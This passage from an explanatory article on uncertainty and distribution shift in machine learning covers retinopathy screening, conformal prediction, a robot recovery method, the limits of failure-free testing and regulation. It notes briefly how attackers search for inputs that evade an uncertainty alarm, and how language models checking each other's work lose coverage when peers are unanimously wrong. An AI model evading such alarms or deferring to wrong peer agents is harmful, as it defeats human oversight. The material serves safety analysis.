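Referral helped about as much on Messidor as on the original source, so the benefit held under a real change of data. In several settings, referring up to 20 per cent of cases also brought the system above the British screening programme's minimum standard of detecting 85 per cent of diseased eyes and clearing 80 per cent of healthy ones.

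The networks' responses to images other than the usual retinal photographs depended on the task. Leibig and colleagues also found that using ordinary softmax outputs to choose cases for referral gave no consistent improvement, but later benchmarks have found softmax confidence competitive. The evidence for referring uncertain cases is therefore stronger than the evidence for using dropout to identify them.

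Prediction sets have transferred less well to new data. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) trained classifiers to grade retinopathy on a five-step scale and calibrated the sets on 366 photographs from the same Indian hospital. Coverage was close to the target on further photographs from that collection. On 1,744 photographs from Messidor-2, another outside collection, a standard method with a 90 per cent target produced sets that contained the correct grade for only 63 per cent of photographs. Raising the target to 95 per cent increased coverage to 71 per cent.

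Coverage fell furthest short for severe retinopathy in a second outside collection, IDRiD. Severe cases made up about 5 per cent of the training photographs but 18 per cent of IDRiD. With one of the classifiers and a 95 per cent target, the standard sets contained the correct grade for 75 per cent of severe cases. Hasan and colleagues then required each set to be an unbroken run of grades, such as "moderate to severe", which raised this to 94.5 per cent. The average set grew only from 2.89 to 3.03 grades, though a set of three grades out of five is already vague. On Messidor-2, the same change raised overall coverage only from 63 to 68 per cent.

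Calibrating severe cases separately would be difficult here. At 5 per cent prevalence, the 366 calibration photographs would include about 18 severe cases, and the conformal formula needs at least 19 to give a finite threshold for a 95 per cent target.

Recalibrating on local data can restore the coverage that prediction sets lose under a distribution shift. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and applied them at two others. The prediction sets lost their coverage at the new clinics, and also when the researchers changed the proportion of tumour images in the data from the original clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it. Each new site would need its own labelled images, and the researchers ask whether a hospital that has them should use them to improve the classifier instead.

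### A robot that hands over control

Robots learning by trial and error can damage themselves and their surroundings. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) presents a method for reducing this risk. Before the robot carries out an action, an evidential network estimates the risk that the action leads to an unsafe event, along with the epistemic uncertainty of that estimate. If either number reaches its threshold, a separate recovery program takes over and steers the robot somewhere safer. The recovery program learned from people guiding the robot out of near-failures by remote control.

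In the hardware test, a robot arm learned to plug a USB connector into a slot without touching forbidden parts of a circuit board or pushing too hard. Each method had three separate three-hour training sessions.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery program | 56 | 0.71 |
| Recovery, ordinary risk estimate | 35 | 0.68 |
| SEVI, risk threshold only | 32 | 0.66 |
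| SEVI, risk and uncertainty thresholds | 15 | 0.83 |

The last two rows use the same network and the same recovery program, so comparing them shows the effect of the uncertainty threshold. Adding it halved the unsafe events and improved the final result. The benefit was smaller in a simulated task with a nut and a peg, where it cut unsafe events by only 14 per cent, from 360 to 310. Uncertainty alone was also a poor trigger. Across all the tasks, combining the thresholds led to 31 per cent fewer unsafe events than using the uncertainty threshold alone.

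It matters less here that an evidential network's uncertainty depends on the designer's settings, because Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The uncertainty only needs to rank situations usefully, so its absolute size doesn't matter. When they trained the network on 10, 50 and then 100 per cent of 200 runs from one failure-prone situation, its uncertainty about new runs from that situation fell with each increase. The method is also faster than an ensemble, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision compared with 8.2.

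SEVI's designers added the warning for unfamiliar conditions, but it was least reliable there. When the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, SEVI recognised 57 per cent of the unsafe runs, down from 82 per cent in familiar conditions. An ensemble recognised 43 per cent. Shithil and Liu state that the method gives no formal guarantee against violations.

### Inputs altered on purpose

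Besides accidental shifts, a system may face an attacker who searches for adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make it fail. Good average performance does not protect against this. If one input in a billion produces a confident error, it will almost never come up in ordinary use, but an attacker who has found it can present it every time. The conformal guarantee also fails, because the attacker chooses the input after studying the system, so the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. If the system has an uncertainty alarm, the attacker can search for inputs that do not trigger it. Outlier training helps mainly against the kinds of change that the developer included.

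Text in the prompt can also mislead language models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated prediction sets for four models on questions they answered alone, then showed them answers from other models. When those answers were unanimously wrong, coverage fell from 90 to 73.9 per cent. Coverage held in the other conditions tested, and improved when the answers were unanimously correct. A rule for when to act and when to escalate also failed when it was calibrated without such pressure. This situation could arise without an attacker in a group of AI agents that check each other's work.

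### What a clean test record proves

Developers often support a safety claim with a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 per cent confidence, the trials rule out every rate for which this chance is below 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

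| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

A robot that completes 50 runs without an unsafe event could still have an unsafe-event rate as high as one in 17 runs, at 95% confidence. If one such event occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Testing is even harder when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose again that 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and that a system handles every ordinary input correctly and fails on every OOD one. It would pass a test of 1,000 random inputs 37 per cent of the time, and a test of 3,000 inputs 5 per cent of the time. A test of 3,000 inputs includes only about three OOD inputs on average, and a system that fails on 63 per cent of such inputs would still handle three of them correctly about 5 per cent of the time.

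Developers can test out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs separately, which needs far fewer trials, but the bound then applies only to the kinds of OOD input they chose. The trials must also be independent. An hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames, but if they all show one sunny road, they are closer to one independent trial than to 108,000.

### What rules and standards ask for

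Regulators generally ask developers to define the conditions in which a system works and to plan for what happens outside them, but they don't specify which uncertainty measure to use.

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, users should receive clear information about a device's intended use, its performance for relevant subgroups, acceptable inputs and known limitations. Manufacturers should monitor models in use.

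UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must detect when it can no longer continue and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no component has broken, such as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. Manufacturers that follow it look for dangerous situations they have not yet thought of.

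The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning comes closest to addressing distance from the training data. The agency asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions the system is designed for. The system should check that its inputs stay within that domain, in both range and distribution, and alert users when they do not.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet, will require instructions that describe a system's limits and the foreseeable circumstances that affect its performance. The people who oversee the system must be able to detect anomalies, override its output and bring it to a safe stop. Developers must also make it robust, for example through backup and fail-safe plans, and protect it against inputs designed to cause errors. The Act does not require an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

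A developer can enforce some operating limits without any uncertainty score. Screening software can often read the camera model from the image file and refuse photographs from a model it was never calibrated for. A car can check its speed, its location and whether its wipers are on.
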